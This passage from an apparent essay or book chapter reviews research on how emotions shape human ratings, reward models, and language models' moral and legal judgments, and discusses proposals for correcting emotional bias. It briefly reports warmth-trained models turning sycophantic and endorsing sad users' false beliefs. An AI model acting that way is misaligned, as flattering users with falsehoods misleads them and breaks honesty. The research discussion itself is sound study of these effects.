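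Suppose a rater always picks the more soothing of two answers. She may value comfort and choose accordingly. She may value honesty but find soothing words hard to resist. She may have no preference and just follow a habit. Or she may hate soothing answers and always pick what she hates. All four explanations predict the same choices, so observing more of her choices won't show which explanation is right.

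Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce it. On this measure, the perverse rater in the fourth explanation is hardly more complicated than the sensible one, so Occam's razor, the principle of choosing the simplest explanation that fits, gives little reason to reject her. A programmer can turn the sensible rater into the perverse one with very little code, by reversing the rater's values and then reversing how she acts on them. The two reversals cancel out, so her ratings stay the same.

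The simplest explanations of a person's behavior may be even worse. A program for "she has no preferences and does π" or "whatever she does is exactly what she wants" needs little more than a description of π, her behavior. A realistic account must also include which biases she has, how strong each one is, and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something. An accurate account would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

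The proof depends on using a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent one in which the true explanation happened to be very short. The claim that a realistic account is much more complicated than the silly ones is a conjecture supported by informal arguments. But the point about reversed values doesn't need that conjecture, and it is enough to show that simplicity alone can't determine what people value. The stakes could be high, because if an AI system has only people's behaviour as evidence of their values, then whatever policy it follows, some set of values that fits the behaviour makes that policy at least half as bad as the worst possible one.

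People guess each other's values every day and often agree, so they must be relying on more than observed behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann call what they add normative assumptions, which are beliefs about what people are likely to value and what counts as a mistake. The Bradley-Terry formula includes the assumption that people choose the better answer with some random error. Any influence that is consistent across raters therefore counts as part of the reward, which is how the soothing answer about the brother scored highest.

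### Data that could separate the two

Better data could help if the developer also makes an assumption about how to interpret it. The simplest way to get more data is to ask the same raters again. Suppose they compare the two answers about the brother two weeks later, when the man's message is no longer fresh, and 73% choose A. The developer has learned that something temporary had shifted the result by 1.6 toward answer B. She can call that shift an error only if she assumes that people judge better once a feeling has faded. This is often reasonable, but Jaggar's angry colleague would object that some people calm down because they have given up. Repeating the question also won't reveal a prejudice that is just as strong two weeks later.

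Mood reports could also help. If raters record how they feel before each session, and irritable raters consistently mark down blunt answers, the developer can estimate that effect and subtract it. This assumes that a rater's earlier mood has no bearing on which answer is better, which few would dispute. The correction works less well for feelings that the answers themselves arouse, since these may be responses to something the developer wants to know about. Raters also have to report their mood beforehand because, after judging, they may blame an answer for irritation they already felt.

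Raters' opinions of their own reactions may be the most useful information. One rater might say, "I picked B because it was kind to him, and kindness should count." Another might say, "I picked B because it cheered me up, but it was bad advice." Both choices are recorded as B, but a developer who trusts these remarks would keep the first and discount the second. She would be assuming that a feeling counts when the person who has it endorses it on reflection.

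Armstrong and Mindermann caution that people miss their own biases and may change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument. Even the order of the questions can change how people describe their values. A rater who has just defended the man's right to be hurt may endorse answer B, but she might have rejected it if the developer had first asked what she would tell her own son.

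## What experiments find when language models meet emotion

A developer who can't tell which feelings shaped her training data can still test the finished model by changing only the emotional content of a question and seeing whether the answer changes. If it does, she has to work out whether the model made a mistake, because the emotion may belong to someone whose feelings matter to the question.

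### A feeling added to the story

In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) tested whether adding emotion to a situation changes how seven language models judge it. They took 4,678 morally disputed situations from the part of Social-Chem-101 drawn from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. For each situation, GPT-5.1 picked one positive and one negative emotion from a list of twelve and wrote each into a separate version. In one example, the narrator buys a puppy from a breeder instead of adopting one from a shelter, "feeling joy" in one version and "feeling remorse" in the other. The seven models rated the original and both altered versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

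This table shows the average change from the original rating, with the standard deviation in brackets. The "8B" in a model's name means it has about eight billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Model | Positive emotion added | Negative emotion added |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 (1.01) | −1.15 (1.64) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 (1.56) | −0.52 (2.29) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 (1.37) | +0.12 (1.35) |
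| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 (1.44) | +0.15 (1.75) |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 (1.08) | −0.45 (1.12) |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 (0.82) | −0.24 (0.79) |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 (1.09) | −0.17 (1.10) |

Positive emotions raised the average rating in six of the seven models, and negative emotions lowered it in five. Ratings changed most in the two smallest models, and Saim and Jiang conclude that more capable models are less susceptible. Their results fit that conclusion reasonably well, but they tested only seven models, and negative emotions lowered the larger Llama model's ratings almost as much as the smaller one's.

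Individual ratings often changed much more than the averages did. Qwen-3-30B's average rating rose by only 0.15 when the narrator had a negative emotion, but the changes had a standard deviation of 1.75, so many individual ratings moved by two points or more, some up and some down. Even GPT-5.1's ratings often moved by about a point. Some of this may be the variation one would get by asking a model the same question twice.

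The instructions probably made the shifts larger. Each model saw all three versions of a situation together, with instructions to consider how much the added emotions changed the acceptability, which suggests that emotion should make a difference. The shifts may be smaller in ordinary use, when a user mentions her feelings in passing without any such hint. But all seven models got the same instructions, so the wording alone can't explain why Qwen-3-8B moved ten times as far as GPT-5.1 when the emotion was positive.

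### The narrator's feeling and the judge's

Saim and Jiang interpret the shifts using affect-as-information, the theory that people consult their current feelings when they judge something. They describe the added emotions as not directly tied to the act, which would make them incidental, like the chaplain's irritation with the slides, so any shift these emotions caused would be a bias.

But the chaplain has to decide a case, while the puppy's buyer is a party to one. The models read that someone in the story had a feeling, rather than being put in a mood themselves, and a competent human judge would often take that feeling into account. One of the experiment's four sentence patterns begins "Out of", which makes the emotion the narrator's motive. If a man hides a bad diagnosis from his grandmother out of compassion, many people will think better of him than if he does it out of anger, and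 with good reason. Another pattern uses an adverb, and cutting off a teenager's internet access angrily is arguably a different act from cutting it off sadly. GPT-5.1 also chose emotions to suit each situation, so most of them would read as feelings about the act itself.

This makes it hard to say what the right rating would have been. Compassion raised ratings more than any other positive emotion, as one would expect from a judge who cares about motives. Pride and relief sometimes lowered them. Saim and Jiang suggest that relief implies the narrator had expected trouble, and that pride in a questionable act may look callous. Both are sensible inferences. Yet they also score each model on "congruence", which is how often positive emotions raise its ratings and negative ones lower them. Qwen-3-8B was congruent 79% of the time, while Gemini-3-Flash was close to 50%. A model that found a cruel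 act more acceptable because the narrator was proud of it would score well on this measure, so a low score might reflect a better understanding of people.

Remorse is the clearest exception to the general pattern, since it is an unpleasant feeling but raised acceptability in most of the models. It also had a strong effect in a separate set of situations on which people mostly agree, adding 1.79 points to Qwen-3-30B's ratings and 0.76 to Llama-3.3-70B's. When Saim and Jiang left out remorse and its usual opposite, relief, negative emotions lowered the average rating in all seven models.

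Whether the models were right to reward remorse depends on what they were rating. A person who regrets hurting her brother is usually easier to forgive, less likely to do it again, and probably a better person than someone who doesn't care. Those are reasons to treat her more leniently, but her regret doesn't make what she did any less harmful. Courts separate judgments of the act from judgments of the person by deciding guilt first and considering remorse at sentencing. The models had to rate both together on a single scale, from clear moral violation to entirely acceptable or praiseworthy. Feeling remorse while still buying the puppy is also odd. One reader might take the remorse as a sign of conscience, and another might think that someone who believes she is doing wrong should stop.

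GPT-5.1's small average shifts are ambiguous for a related reason, as Saim and Jiang acknowledge. The model may be good at ignoring feelings that don't matter, or it may miss feelings that do. Saim and Jiang deliberately left out any explanation of why the narrator felt as he did, to isolate the emotion, so their results can't separate the two possibilities. An experimenter could do so by comparing a narrator who is sad because his football team lost with one who acts out of spite, since a good judge would ignore the sadness and respond to the spite.

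Pratik Sachdeva and Tom van Nuenen reached a nearly opposite conclusion in *Normative evaluation of large language models with everyday moral dilemmas* (2025), which used posts from the same Reddit forum. As Saim and Jiang summarise it, the models overlooked emotional cues that human raters relied on for their verdicts. The two findings may be compatible, because a model could easily miss bitterness that a long post only implies and still overreact to the word "bitterly". A reader of a full post has to infer the narrator's feelings from how he tells the story, while attending to many other details. Saim and Jiang's sentences state the feeling outright, and nothing else changes.

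### Fair claims made angrily

The second half of Saim and Jiang's experiment is easier to interpret because its items have something closer to correct answers. They took 1,008 items from the justice part of the ETHICS collection, which come in groups of four nearly identical claims, two reasonable and two unreasonable. For example, one narrator thinks she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner because it's their anniversary, while another expects it because she cheated on him. The researchers gave every claim in a group the same pair of emotions, so they could check whether the models still rated the reasonable claims higher.

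The two averages usually stayed in the same order. Depending on the model, the order flipped in 3% to 18% of groups with a positive emotion and in 3% to 20% with a negative one. (Saim and Jiang write 4% to 20% in their discussion, but their table gives 3% for GPT-5.1.) Llama-3.1-8B had the highest rate, and GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Qwen-3-30B never went above 4%. If the 1,008 items make 252 complete groups, the highest rate is about 50 groups and the lowest about eight.

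These flips are not necessarily all errors. The researchers compared each model's order with its own earlier order, not with the correct labels, so a flip would be an improvement if the model had first preferred the unreasonable claims. Their formula also seems to count a tie as a flip. The same word can also carry different information in different claims. Remorse makes sense if a woman has cheated on her boyfriend, but if a woman feels remorse on her anniversary, a reader may wonder whether she has done something wrong.

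Saim and Jiang also report "collapse", a narrowing of the gap between reasonable and unreasonable claims, in 18% to 52% of groups with positive emotions and 30% to 58% with negative ones. The flips are better evidence, because even a tiny narrowing counts as collapse, and the gap would still shrink in about half of the groups if emotion only changed the ratings at random.

The results for anger are the most troubling. Anger lowered Qwen-3-8B's ratings of reasonable claims by 1.50 points on average and Qwen-3-30B's by 2.02. Suppose a tenant is angry because her landlord kept her deposit even though she left the flat spotless. Her anger might affect whether she should phone him today or tomorrow, but not whether she deserves her deposit. A model that rates her claim two points lower because she is angry makes the mistake Alison Jaggar warned about, of counting an injured person's anger against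 her.

Saim and Jiang also report that negative emotions lower the ratings of reasonable claims more than those of unreasonable ones. This may be partly an effect of the scale, since a claim that starts near 1 can't fall much further. The difference would still matter in practice, because people with reasonable claims are often upset.

Compassion caused a different problem by moving two models' ratings in opposite directions. When attached to unreasonable claims, it raised Qwen-3-8B's ratings by 1.47 and lowered GPT-OSS-20B's by 1.48. At least one of these shifts must be wrong, whatever the right response to compassion is in such cases.

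### Four human raters

Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the same pattern and that this leaves an "alignment gap" in current models. Their evidence is a small study in which four people rated 100 of the Reddit situations, each in all three versions.

| Rater | Average rating of the originals | Change with a positive emotion | Change with a negative emotion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.79 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
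| 2 | 3.55 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | 4.07 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | 3.87 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| All four | 3.82 | +0.20 | +0.25 |

The average human rating rose from 3.82 to 4.02 with positive emotions and to 4.07 with negative ones, so people didn't seem to judge the narrator more harshly for a negative feeling. Saim and Jiang suggest that the raters saw it as a sign of extenuating circumstances. But most of the increase with negative emotions came from the fourth rater. The average for the other three rose only from 3.80 to 3.85, and the first rater's ratings followed a pattern much like a language model's.

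Four raters are too few to show what people in general do. The results for single emotions are even weaker, since a hundred situations split among six negative emotions leave about 17 for each. But all four raters became more lenient when the narrator felt remorse, as did most of the models, which is some reason to think that the models learned this from people. The raters disagreed about anger, and their average changes ranged from a fall of 1.1 to a rise of 0.6.

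The gap also depends on the model. GPT-5.1's average shifts were about as large as the human ones, though its ratings fell with negative emotions while the human average rose. Qwen-3-8B's shifts were about five times as large. Agreement with people wouldn't settle whether a response is a bias, because people are biased too. If four raters all marked down angry tenants, a model that matched them would share their bias.

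### When the user is upset

Emotion may also come from the person asking the question. In *Do Emotions in Prompts Matter?*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) put a sentence expressing happiness, sadness, fear, anger, disgust or surprise before questions from six standard tests, which covered school mathematics, medical examinations, reading comprehension, common sense, difficult general reasoning and everyday social situations. GPT-4o wrote the sentences under instructions not to change the questions, which Qwen3-14B, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V3.2 then answered.

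This is a cleaner test of incidental emotion than Saim and Jiang's, because the answer to a sum is the same however the user feels, so any change for the worse is an error. Most changes in accuracy were close to zero. Accuracy was especially stable in mathematics and medicine, and varied more on tasks involving social situations. Stronger wording ("I am extremely sad" instead of "I am sad") made little extra difference on the medical questions. Four graduate students also wrote their own emotional sentences for 250 of those questions, in case GPT-4o's had been unconvincing, and the results followed the same pattern.

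A model's accuracy can stay the same while its answers change, for example if it gets ten questions wrong that it used to get right and ten right that it used to get wrong. Zhao and colleagues found signs of something like this. They trained a small program to choose the best emotional sentence for each question, and it improved accuracy more reliably than any fixed emotion did. It could only do so if the emotional wording was changing some answers. They describe emotional tone as a weak signal whose effect depends on the question.

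None of the six tests requires a moral verdict, so they offer limited reassurance. The greater variation on social questions is consistent with models being more easily swayed where feelings might be relevant. Zhao and colleagues' users also never said what they believed the answer was, whereas a sad user who adds that she's sure the answer is 45 gives the model a belief to agree with.

For *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable and more sycophantic* (2025), Lujain Ibrahim, Franziska Sofia Hafner and Luc Rocher gave five language models extra training to make their answers warmer, then compared each with its original version. The warmer versions had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher on tasks such as answering medical questions and resisting conspiracy theories. They were also more likely to endorse a user's false belief, particularly if the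 user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests of ability held up, so a developer who looked only at those tests would have missed these problems.

Sadness is a good reason to change how one answers somebody. A doctor might sit down, speak more slowly and leave the statistics for later, but sadness is never a reason to tell a patient that a useless remedy works. In the warm models, a feeling that was relevant to the tone of an answer seems to have affected its factual content. OpenAI had a similar problem with GPT-4o in 2025, but the company had changed several things at once, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues changed the training in one direction and could compare the models before and after.

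### Outrage and punishment

*Outraged AI* (Hao Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies emotions that language models attribute to themselves, using a task that economists call third-party punishment. A player sees one person divide money unfairly with another, and can give up some of her own money to make the unfair person lose some of his. People often do this although they gain nothing, and anger seems to be a large part of why.

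The models punished unfairness too, and they reported more negative emotion when a division was more unfair. They punished more when the researchers prompted them to report their emotions, and they were less sensitive than people to the cost of punishing. Zhao and colleagues mention related work in which emotionally charged descriptions led models to punish more heavily.

Punishing unfairness, and punishing greater unfairness more, isn't obviously wrong. If the models' reports of anger followed the size of the unfairness, the anger was at least about the right thing. The extra punishment that came from asking models to describe their feelings is harder to defend. The division of the money was just as unfair before the description as after, so the increase had no basis in what the person had done.

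A model that has just written that it is outraged may go on to make the sort of decision that outraged people make because it learned to continue text consistently. That wouldn't require it to feel anything. The low sensitivity to cost may arise because a language model has no use for money, whereas a human player who gives up two dollars has two dollars less to spend. Anyone who used such a model to enforce rules in an online game or recommend fines would get the heavier punishments whatever the cause.

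### A war-crimes appeal

So far the models have mostly shifted with the emotion, a little or a lot, but experiments on legal questions have turned out very differently. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o an appeal in a war-crimes case from the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn had earlier given the same appeal to 31 American federal judges. In its four versions, the defendant was either sympathetic or unsympathetic, and the lower court's decision either agreed or conflicted with precedent (what courts had decided in earlier cases).

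On the official view, precedent should affect appeal judges' rulings and the defendant's likeability should not. GPT-4o's rulings fitted this view, depending strongly on precedent and not on sympathy. The human judges were influenced by sympathy, and precedent had much less effect on them. Law students who had done the same experiment resembled GPT-4o.

Posner and Saran then tried to make the model behave more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule, and they told it outright to consider sympathy. In the first version of their paper, from January 2025, they reported little success with these prompts, and in the revised abstract they report none. According to a summary of the paper, Posner and Saran's *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025), GPT-4o would sometimes acknowledge the sympathetic facts and then dismiss them as legally irrelevant. (The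 language model Claude wrote this summary, and the two researchers lightly edited it.)

The comparison includes only thirty-one human judges, about eight for each of the four versions, so two or three unusual judges could change the result. Posner described the influence of sympathy on the judges as "at the margins" in an April 2026 lecture, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* But the finding is easier to believe because Wistrich and colleagues found gaps in the same direction among many more judges.

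### Kansas, Nebraska and no mistakes

Posner and Saran followed this with *Silicon Formalism* (2026), which repeats an experiment by Daniel Klerman and Spamann. A driver has an accident in Kansas or Nebraska and injures a friend who is riding along. A court in Wyoming or South Dakota has to decide whether Kansas or Nebraska law applies. One of the two courts must use a fairly rigid rule, and the other a more flexible standard. Lawtee Blog's *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* adds that the experimenters varied how sympathetic the parties were, and that 61 federal judges took part.

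GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro chose the legally correct state every time in every version, so sympathy can't have changed their rulings. The judges made errors under both the rule and the standard. They followed the law somewhat more often under the rule, though the difference could have been due to chance.

The score is impressive, but the task is narrow. Deciding which state's law governs a car accident is a technical exercise that a federal judge would often leave to a clerk and may not have done herself in years. An "error" here means any departure from the law as the experimenters read it. Posner and Saran caution that when the law sets a flexible standard, a judge who departs from the obvious reading may be using the discretion the standard gives her. Her departure would count as an error whether she used that discretion well or badly.

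The models' training data may also have included these experiments. Spamann and Klöhn published theirs in 2016, long before OpenAI trained GPT-4o. A model trained on descriptions of judges swayed by a likeable war criminal might have learned that being swayed was the wrong answer.

### Better judges or worse ones

One can read these results as good news. Under the law, similar cases should come out the same way, and a likeable person has no more right to win an appeal than an unpleasant one. On this reading, GPT-4o decided as judges promise to and mostly believe they do, while the human judges let an irrelevant feeling influence them.

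Posner and Saran, by contrast, argue in their summary that experienced judges are generally better at judging than law students, so a model that resembles the students probably lacks something. In his lecture, Posner asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?" The model may lack the ability to see when following precedent strictly would produce an injustice. They allow that a model might be useful where emotion would cloud a judge's thinking, but doubt there are many such cases.

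Most people wouldn't want a student as a judge, but probably because students haven't learned to tell when a witness is lying, run a courtroom or deal with a frightened defendant. That inexperience doesn't make them wrong to follow precedent. Experience can also teach bad habits, so the difference between judges and students doesn't show which group has the better approach to sympathy.

The design of the war-crimes experiment also counts against the idea that the judges were showing wisdom. The precedent was the same in both versions, so a judge who refused to follow it because she thought it unjust would have had the same reason to refuse whether the defendant was pleasant or unpleasant. Instead, the judges' rulings depended on who the defendant was. A sympathetic defendant may help people notice an injustice they would otherwise miss, but a judge who has noticed it owes the same ruling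 to a defendant she dislikes.

The appeal tested GPT-4o only where sympathy was supposed to be irrelevant, so it doesn't show that the model would be a good judge in general. A model that can distinguish cases where sympathy matters would give the same rulings here as one that always ignores it, but the two would behave very differently at a sentencing hearing, where sympathy can be a proper response to the evidence. GPT-4o still ignored sympathy when the researchers told it to consider it, which is slightly worrying, although ignoring it was legally correct in that case. An experimenter could learn more by giving the same model the same defendant twice, once on appeal and once for sentencing, and checking whether his remorse changed only the sentence.

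### Why the results differ

Making a defendant sympathetic does not change one language model's judgments, while another model takes two points off a fair claim because the claimant is angry. Nobody has yet shown why the models differ, and the explanations that follow are conjectures.

Posner suggests that models learn law largely from judicial opinions, which contain what he calls the "official story" of how judges decide. A judge who was moved by a defendant's sick child will usually write about statutes and precedents. A model trained on thousands of such opinions would learn that rulings follow from legal reasons, because the text contains almost nothing else. On a Reddit forum, by contrast, people describe a quarrel along with their feelings about it, and others answer with a verdict that often mentions those feelings. Saim and Jiang think that models learn links between emotional words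 and moral verdicts from such writing. If both suggestions are right, the models are imitating two kinds of writing, and the lack of emotion in the legal kind may partly reflect what judges leave out of their opinions rather than how they decide.

The tasks also differ. Whether precedent supports a decision doesn't depend on anyone's feelings, and a legal case file contains pages of material for working it out. When the question is how acceptable something is, whoever answers has to choose the standard. Saim and Jiang's experiment also changed only the emotion between versions, and the prompt pointed to it. The war-crimes appeal would be a fairer comparison if the prompt had shown GPT-4o both defendants side by side and asked how much the difference between them mattered.

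Some of the contrast may come from the models rather than the tasks. The large shifts in everyday judgment came mostly from small models, while Posner and Saran used large commercial ones. GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Flash are close relatives of the two models that made no errors about Kansas and Nebraska, and their everyday judgments also shifted little on average. None of these experiments gave the same model both a legal case and an everyday quarrel. Until one does, a company that sells an AI arbitrator can't cite the model's resistance to emotion on points of law as evidence that it will treat an angry tenant fairly.

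The reasons models give don't help much in choosing between these explanations. GPT-4o wrote that sympathy was legally irrelevant, and Saim and Jiang's models each supplied a sentence to justify their ratings. But Posner points out that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision, and Haidt made the same complaint about people.

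## Proposals for filtering emotional inputs in AI systems

Some language models rate a tenant's fair claim lower because the tenant is angry. Developers could prevent this by changing the training data, correcting the judgments the model learns to make, or limiting how much any one moral view can affect its behavior. Researchers have proposed all three, but others think that removing emotion would be a mistake.

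### Choosing what raters see

The simplest way to stop raters from reacting to something irrelevant is not to show it to them. *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values* (Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues, 2020) tried this with kidney exchanges, which help patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them. If Ann's husband could give a kidney to Bob, and Bob's sister could give one to Ann, the two pairs can swap. An algorithm looks for the set of swaps that gets kidneys to the most people. Sometimes several sets would help equally many, and the researchers wanted to break those ties with human values.

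The researchers first asked 100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to name four characteristics of patients that a kidney policy morally ought to take into account, and four that it ought not to. The characteristics people most often wanted counted were age (80 for, 10 against), health problems that people generally see as within a patient's control (53 for, 5 against), and other health problems (44 for, 9 against). The researchers kept these three. They had mentioned age as an example, which probably raised its score. Most participants didn't think race should count, so the next survey didn't mention the patients' race.

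In that survey, 289 other people chose between every possible pair of eight imaginary patients, making 8,092 choices in all. The researchers fitted the Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use for reward models. In the researchers' version, the chance of choosing patient A over patient B is A's score divided by the sum of the two scores.

| Patient | How often people chose this patient | Score |
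|---|---|---|
| 30, one drink a month, healthy | 94% | 1 |
| 30, one drink a month, skin cancer in remission | 77% | 0.236 |
| 30, five drinks a day, healthy | 63% | 0.103 |
| 70, one drink a month, healthy | 56% | 0.070 |
| 30, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 44% | 0.036 |
| 70, one drink a month, skin cancer in remission | 36% | 0.024 |
| 70, five drinks a day, healthy | 24% | 0.011 |
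| 70, five drinks a day, skin cancer in remission | 6% | 0.003 |

Finally, they simulated five years of a kidney exchange twenty times, with and without these scores as tie-breakers. The algorithm matched about 62% of pairs either way. Without the scores, every kind of patient was equally likely to get a match, but with them, patients at the top of the table got one nearly twice as often as those at the bottom. Almost all of the difference fell on patients who were already hard to match because of their blood type, such as those with type O.

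The researchers then replaced the scores with nearly equal ones, from 1 down to 0.993, in the same order. This made very little difference, so the ranking mattered and the size of the gaps didn't. A feeling that makes raters a bit harsher on patients they already rank low would therefore hardly change who gets a kidney, but one that reverses the order of two patients could change it a lot.

Freedman and colleagues admit that leaving race out still allows "more subtle and hidden forms of bias". If heavy drinking is more common in one racial group than another, for example, a ranking that penalises drinkers will penalise that group. The method restricts which characteristics raters can respond to, but their feelings about a characteristic that everyone approved can still affect the ranking. The raters treated five drinks a day as worse than skin cancer in remission. They may have been thinking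 about how long the new kidney would last, or they may have despised drinkers, and their choices would look the same either way.

The survey method also depends on respondents having decent views about what should count. In a society where most people thought a patient's caste should matter, caste would end up on the list of approved characteristics. Restricting a description to approved characteristics can also leave out moral evidence. Someone who judged the pig kidney transplant from a short list of them would not learn that the surgeon talked about his patient as a test bed.

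The researchers don't recommend using their scores in a real exchange. They would want patients, donors and hospital staff to help set the scores, with expert advice on questions such as the outlook for someone with skin cancer in remission.

### Choosing the raters

Instead of changing the questions, a developer could select whose answers to learn from. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, argue that developers shouldn't aim for neutral training data, because perfect neutrality is impossible and calling data neutral can hide a political position. They propose favouring data that shows ethically desirable traits. In 2021, Hagendorff had proposed selecting training data by ethically assessing the behaviour that produced it. For moral judgments, this might mean learning more from raters who are fair and patient, and little or nothing from raters who are cruel.

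I doubt that anyone wants a bully's ratings in a model that is supposed to be kind.

Accepting whoever signs up to rate is also a form of selection. But if developers choose raters for their fairness, the developers' own feelings can affect whom they consider fair. A developer who finds anger unpleasant may conclude that angry raters are unreasonable and exclude them, losing the people Alison Jaggar thought were often the first to notice an injustice. A developer who dislikes squeamish people might exclude raters who are easily disgusted. If Dan Kahan is right that disgust helps people recognise cruelty, excluding these raters would make the model worse at recognising it.

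Developers who select raters risk favoring people whose verdicts they like. The risk is smaller if they select for something other than verdicts. They can drop people who didn't read the case or got its facts wrong, and they can set their criteria before seeing any answers. Selecting for compassion is riskier, because compassionate people may reach different verdicts about punishment, and the developers may have chosen compassion because they like those verdicts. Fabi and Hagendorff describe their ideas as tentative and leave the technical details to others.

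### An adviser without passions

Other proposals accept people's judgments and try to improve on them. *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) describes software that people could consult before making a moral decision. Users tell it what they value, or it infers their values from their answers about various cases. It then gathers facts about their options and ranks the options by how well they fit those values. For example, if a user who cares about animals wants to eat out, it would find a restaurant that serves no meat from intensive farms. A group of moral experts would add basic "moral filters" so that nobody could use the software to plan a murder or a theft.

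This adviser is modeled on the ideal observer, which the philosopher Roderick Firth described in 1952. Firth's observer knows every non-moral fact, can picture all of them at once, has no personal interests or passions, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. It gives everyone the same answer, whereas the artificial adviser always tells users what they should do given their own principles.

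Giubilini and Savulescu respond to the objection that an adviser without emotions would miss much of morality. They argue that emotions matter for the functions they serve, and that software could serve some of these functions better. Emotions stand in for calculations that people have no time to make, but that the adviser could make. They also help people notice morally relevant features of a situation, which the adviser could point out. The adviser could also tell someone that anger or compassion would be appropriate.

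They concede that the adviser can't replace emotion entirely. If approving of something is itself an emotional attitude, as Hume thought, then a person needs emotion to accept the advice. She also needs emotion to act on it. To deal with feelings that interfere at these points, they suggest adding sensors that warn her when her body is in a state that might distort her decision. One study linked low blood glucose to aggression between spouses, so a sensor might prompt her to eat before continuing an argument.

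The answer about calculation is convincing for problems like choosing a restaurant. The answer about attention is weaker, because the adviser uses the user's existing standards to find what matters. The nurse's disgust at the transplant was useful because it might have been a response to a concern that nobody had yet thought to list. An adviser working only from the committee's list would have had no reason to mention that concern.

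Emotion also affects the principles the adviser starts with. If the adviser learns a man's principles by asking what he thinks of various cases, and he condemns gay sex because it disgusts him, the adviser will treat his disgust as one of his principles and apply it consistently and without emotion. The experts' filters might stop it, but only if the experts agree that it is a prejudice. The sensors wouldn't help much, since a racing heart doesn't show whether someone is angry about the case or about something else.

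Giubilini and Savulescu expect users to find some of the adviser's advice hard to accept, and they allow users to change their principles in response. A strict utilitarian might learn that she ought to give away half her income, and decide that a third is enough or that she isn't a utilitarian after all. This is a sensible use of intuition, but it means that users rely on their feelings to accept or reject the advice, even though the system was designed to protect them from the influence of those feelings.

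### Predicting an unbiased judgment

In *How AI Can Aid Bioethics* (2021), Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who worked on the kidney study, and Joshua August Skorburg propose surveying people about which characteristics should matter and fitting a model to their choices. The model would then predict what people would choose if they weren't affected by ignorance, confusion and bias. Users would have less power to undo this correction.

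Suppose a rater's choices between patients imply that she values a pleasant face at 0.6 on the reward scale and having a young child at 0.4. She would then choose a pleasant-looking patient without a young child over a plain-looking one with a young child about 55% of the time. She says that looks shouldn't count and that children should. If the developer sets the value of a pleasant face to zero and changes nothing else, the predicted figure falls to 40%, and the parent is now favored. These numbers are invented, but the method has an advantage over hiding faces from the start, because it lets the developer measure how much looks affected the rater's choices.

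The rater's own opinion is the standard here, so the correction removes only influences she disowns and would leave in disgust that she thinks is wise. Correcting for ignorance is harder, because nobody has observed the judgment the model is supposed to predict. A developer could check some predictions by giving people the missing information and asking them again, but that wouldn't work for questions that even experts can't answer, or for biases that persist no matter how much information people have.

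### Extrapolated wishes

In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, proposed a much more ambitious correction called coherent extrapolated volition. A very powerful AI system would work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished they were, and had developed further together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

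The idea is easy to accept in simple cases. If a woman asks for box A because she thinks it contains a diamond, and the diamond is in box B, then in a clear sense she wants box B. Similarly, a man who finds interracial marriage disgusting because of lies in his schoolbooks might stop objecting once he knew they were lies.

A man may know all the facts and still be disgusted. The result then depends on what sort of person he wishes he were. The extrapolation should weaken his disgust if he is ashamed of it, but might strengthen it if he is proud of it, and he may be ashamed on some days and proud on others. Yudkowsky wanted people's own wishes to determine how the system extrapolates those wishes, which avoids imposing a programmer's ideals on everybody. But this also means that a person's prejudice can influence the procedure that is meant to correct it.

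Requiring agreement gives some protection, since one group's prejudice wouldn't be enough to determine the result. A prejudice that nearly everyone shared would still affect the result if it survived the extrapolation. Nobody knows how to carry out the calculation, so coherent extrapolated volition is better understood as a goal than as a procedure a developer could follow.

### Intuitions and principles in language models

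Developers already do something closer to reflective equilibrium, the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments that Julian Savulescu and colleagues adapted for public policy. In Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles. The philosopher Matthew Brophy argued in 2025 that wide reflective equilibrium, which also considers background theories, is a good way to understand this kind of training. He thought it could also improve the training by making the principles easier to revise.

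Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. It tells Claude to take moral intuitions seriously as data even when nobody can justify them systematically, and not to commit to one fixed ethical framework. It also tells Claude to suspect its own reasoning if it leads to a serious conflict with basic values that most people share.

This advice gives intuitions more protection than a strict rationalist would. Under it, Claude should distrust a clever argument that murder is fine, which seems right. But it could also protect a widespread prejudice from a good argument, unless Claude can tell which shared values are basic.

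A model's intuitions also come partly from angry posts and from raters whose moods are unknown, so a model that treats its intuitions as data may be relying on those feelings again, with no information about their source. Reflection could still help, for instance by showing that an intuition about landlords conflicts with the model's judgments about everyone else. But if the same feeling affected both the model's intuitions and its principles, they might be fully consistent with each other and both be wrong.

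### Correcting people or replacing them

Each of these corrections risks replacing a person's views instead of correcting them. Suppose a system changes a man's views until he no longer objects to anything his government does, and he says he is grateful. His gratitude doesn't show that the system corrected a mistake, because successful brainwashing would produce it too.

It helps to ask a person beforehand which feelings he would not want to act on. Suppose he says, "If my disgust comes from false stories, I don't want to act on it." If the stories turn out to be false, a system that discounts his disgust is following his own rule. It matters that his disgust could also have passed the test. A system that looked only for reasons to discount his feelings would be steering him, even if everything it told him was true.

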